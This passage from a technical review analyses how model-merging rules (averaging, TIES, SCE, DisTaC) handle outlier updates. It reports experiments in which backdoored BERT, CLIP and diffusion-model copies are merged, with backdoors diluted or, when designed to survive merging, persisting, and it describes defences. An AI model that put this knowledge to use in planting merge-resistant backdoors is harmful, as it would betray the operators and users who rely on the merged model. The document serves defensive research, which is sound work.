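*Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) specifies that the third step averages only nonzero entries, so copies that left a parameter unchanged do not dilute another copy's change to it. The table shows the result for one parameter when ten copies have equal weights and all nonzero entries survive the first step.

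| Changes made by the ten copies | Mean | Median | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One +1, nine 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nine +0.1, one −1 | −0.01 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Nine +0.1, one +1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

In the first row, TIES keeps a specialist's change at full strength, whereas the median erases it. The drawback appears in the second row, where nine copies agree on a small increase and the tenth has a decrease larger than all nine combined. TIES picks the sign with the larger total magnitude, regardless of how many copies share it, so it picks the tenth copy's sign. It then drops the other nine entries, so the result is the outlier's full value, a hundred times the size of the plain mean.

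TIES has the same breakdown point as the mean, because one copy with a large enough entry can win the sign vote and move the average arbitrarily far. Giving each copy one vote would correct the second row but not the third, where the outlier has the majority's sign and is still included in the average. Like every rule that relies on agreement, this version would also keep any drift that most copies share.

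SCE is the nearest thing to a stricter vote. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* describes it as keeping a parameter's changes only if all copies changed it in the same direction. Any single copy can therefore block a change, and one copy with every sign reversed could return the merge to the base model. Even ten honest copies would agree on only about one parameter in 500 if their signs were random.

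Other methods use "outlier" to mean an unusual entry within a copy's update rather than an unusual copy. Model Breadcrumbs masks such entries, according to the survey *Deep Model Merging* (2024). *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes weights meant to prevent large updates from dominating, but its formula, taken literally, seems to do the reverse. For each layer, it adds up the unusually large entries of a copy's update, judged against other entries in the same row of that update, and makes the copy's weight proportional to the total. An update 30 times as long with the same pattern of entries has a total 30 times as large, so in the ten-copy example the outlier copy would get 30/39 of the weight and contribute about 23 instead of 3.0. The method improved results by 1 to 3 per cent over earlier merging methods on models trained to be helpful, honest and harmless,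 but those results do not test how it handles one extremely long update.

### Measured effects of a long update

Ordinary training choices affect the length of an honest copy's update. In *DisTaC*, Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on eight image-classification tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold made the updates five to seven times as long. They then merged eight copies, one of them trained at the higher rate, and repeated the merge so that each task's copy was the outlier once. The table gives the merged model's accuracy as a percentage of what the separate copies achieved on their own tasks. "Consensus" merging keeps changes only to parameters that matter to at least a set number of copies.

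| Method | All copies trained alike | One long update | One long update, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 78.0% | 71.8% | 78.2% |
| Consensus | 82.8% | 77.0% | 82.2% |
| TIES | 82.0% | 66.4% | 81.0% |

TIES lost the most accuracy, as expected, because its vote weights updates by size. It went from clearly better than task arithmetic to clearly worse. In a larger version of the network, its average accuracy fell from 91.9 to 79.5 per cent. The separate copies were about as accurate as before, so the long update did not come from a bad model. The averages include the outlier's own task, so the loss on the other seven may be larger.

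Yoshida and colleagues explain the result with a calculation. If two perpendicular updates are added and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, the sum has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ with the longer and $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ with the shorter. If the longer update is five times as long, these are 0.98 and 0.20. They conclude that the merged model behaves like the copy with the longer update.

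This explanation is incomplete. Adding a longer, perpendicular update leaves the shorter one at its full length in the sum. Under the linear approximation that Yoshida and colleagues use, the shorter update also has the same effect on the outputs as before. The harm must come from the longer update's side effects on inputs from other tasks, which grow with that update's length. Two updates can be perpendicular overall and still interfere on particular inputs.

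Their repair, DisTaC, shortens the long update and then briefly retrains the shortened copy to reproduce the original copy's predictions on unlabelled examples from its task. The retraining is necessary because shortening alone can ruin the copy's performance on that task. The scaling in the ten-copy example, which reduces the outlier to a thirtieth of its length, has this drawback. DisTaC suits an honest specialist, but it could be counterproductive for a copy with unwanted behaviour, because the retraining may restore the behaviour that the shortening had weakened.

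Factors other than long updates can also harm a merge. When Yoshida and colleagues trained all eight copies with label smoothing, which makes a model less certain of its answers, task arithmetic fell from 78.0 to 58.3 per cent and TIES from 82.0 to 62.0, although no copy had an unusually long update.

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a more lopsided result with two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google language model. They trained one copy to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale, and the other to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. The refusal copy had about 29 times as many training examples, and its update was four to five times as long in every layer. The cosine similarity between the two updates was 0.011. All merges weighted the two copies equally.

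| Model | Correct harm grades | Disguised attacks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading copy | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal copy | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| TIES after randomly dropping changes (DARE-TIES) | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

TIES resolved 73.5 per cent of the sign conflicts in favour of the refusal copy, and in this case the merged model also behaved almost exactly like that copy. Plain averaging preserved only slightly more of the grading skill.

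It is harder to tell whether length was the cause. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal copy on as few examples as the grading copy, which cut the number of large parameter changes about fortyfold. The merged model still lost the grading skill, with an accuracy of 10.5 per cent under averaging and 0.4 per cent under TIES. Only DARE-TIES reversed the pattern, with 20.0 per cent accuracy in grading and 29.2 per cent of attacks refused. Choudhary and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that length matters, but acknowledge that the retrained copy was also worse at refusing and that they did not merge the original copies with their lengths equalised.

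Another possible cause is that averaging halves the grading copy's update, which may leave it too weak to make the merged model produce grades. Random guessing among four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so accuracies near zero suggest that the merged models often gave no usable grade. That would mean they had lost the answer format, which is a different failure from a stronger copy's update overriding the grading copy's.

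### How much of an unsafe copy survives

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed early on that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He et al., 2024) instead proposed merging as a way to fix unsafe models.

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, and planted a different backdoor in each of five copies. They averaged each backdoored copy with one clean copy, and then averaged all five with the clean copy. The table gives the share of texts containing the trigger that the model misclassified as the attacker intended.

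| Trigger | Backdoored copy alone | Averaged with one clean copy | All six averaged | Clean copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The last column is the right comparison, because altering a text also causes errors in a clean model. By that standard, averaging six copies removed most of the backdoors' effect, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93 per cent. Five of the six copies were backdoored, and no robust rule has a guarantee with such a hostile majority, but these backdoors were not coordinated. The five copies had the same legitimate task and training settings, and each backdoor was present in only one copy,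 so averaging reinforced the common skill and reduced each backdoor's contribution to a sixth.

The dilution was less complete on a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, where the six-copy average still misclassified 26.5 per cent of texts with triggers, compared with 15.4 per cent for a clean model.

Yang, Tang and colleagues obtained a much worse result when the copies had different tasks. They merged six CLIP models, two of which had backdoors. With the best merging method they tested, the backdoors still succeeded on more than 70 per cent of images in the affected tasks. The success rate also rose on a task whose own copy was clean, presumably because the copies share parameters that serve several tasks. The result was probably worse than Arora and colleagues' for two reasons. No clean copy had learned the affected tasks, so nothing in the merge counteracted the backdoors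 there. Several merging methods for different tasks also use a λ well above 1/n, which preserves more of each copy's skill and more of any backdoor.

Their defence searches for input perturbations that change the merged model's predictions, identifies the parameters most sensitive to them, and resets those parameters to the base model's values. It lowered the backdoor success rate by 2 to 10 percentage points and reduced accuracy by about one point, so much of the problem remained.

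Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, averaged pairs of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One or both models in each pair had a backdoor. Plain averaging eliminated the backdoor in ten of 14 cases. In another case the backdoor worked in 0.2 per cent of attempts, and in the other three it worked in 48 to 100 per cent. Each model had a weight of one half in all 14 cases, so a model's weight in the average is a poor predictor of how much of its behaviour survives. This agrees with the backdoor experiments in federated learning.

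The three cases with high success rates all involved a backdoor designed to survive merging. Pawlak and colleagues likewise report that attackers who plan for a merge can overcome much of the dilution. Operators should therefore not treat the results for ordinary backdoors as a guarantee.

The defence in *DiffSafeMerge* works without knowledge of the trigger. It removes one block of one copy's update at a time, compares how the merged model responds to clean and disturbed images with and without that block, and repeats this at several mixing ratios. It then shrinks the suspicious blocks towards the base model, as long as the loss on clean images rises by no more than 2 per cent. The freed weight goes to the base model rather than the other copies, since one of those might also be compromised. No backdoor succeeded after this treatment in 768 or 3,072 attempts per condition. However, the quality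 of ordinary images varied considerably, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the method certifies complete removal.

Averaging dilutes safety training just as it dilutes backdoors. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed the safety-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language worsened to roughly the base model's level, while knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed. The same effect can be useful when a copy has lost its safety training during later fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging the fine-tuned copy with its earlier version reduces the loss of safety and still improves performance on the new task.

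In both cases the operator knows which model is safe. *AlignMerge* (2025) also relies on this knowledge. It found that plain merges of several language models drifted away from a trusted safety-trained copy's answers to harmful prompts, often without becoming toxic enough for a classifier to flag. It therefore constrains the merge to stay close to that copy. Like the server's clean dataset in FLTrust, the trusted copy gives the operator a standard that can't be obtained by comparing the other copies with each other.

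### One merge compared with many rounds

A single merge gives the operator fewer updates to compare than a long training run does. Most of these experiments merge only two to ten copies. With two copies, one deviant is half the group, so no rule based on the updates alone can guarantee protection against it.

Each participant also submits its copy only once, which rules out participant momentum and ratings like Gauntlet's. An operator therefore cannot tell a participant whose training always gives unusual results from one that had a single bad training run.

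Separate fine-tuning also gives the copies more time to drift apart, because no new round resets them to common parameters. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that interference between copies increases with the length of fine-tuning and the number of copies. A merged model usually goes straight into use, so no later round corrects a bad merge or gradually removes a backdoor.

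A single merge has some advantages. Small shifts cannot accumulate over thousands of rounds, because there is only one. The operator can also take as long as needed to examine the result. With ten copies, the operator can leave out each in turn and measure what changes, which takes only ten further merges. Doing this in every round of a large training run would be impractical. The test would reveal a copy whose long update damages the others' skills, like the one in Yoshida and colleagues' experiment, but not a backdoor, unless the test inputs happened to include the trigger.
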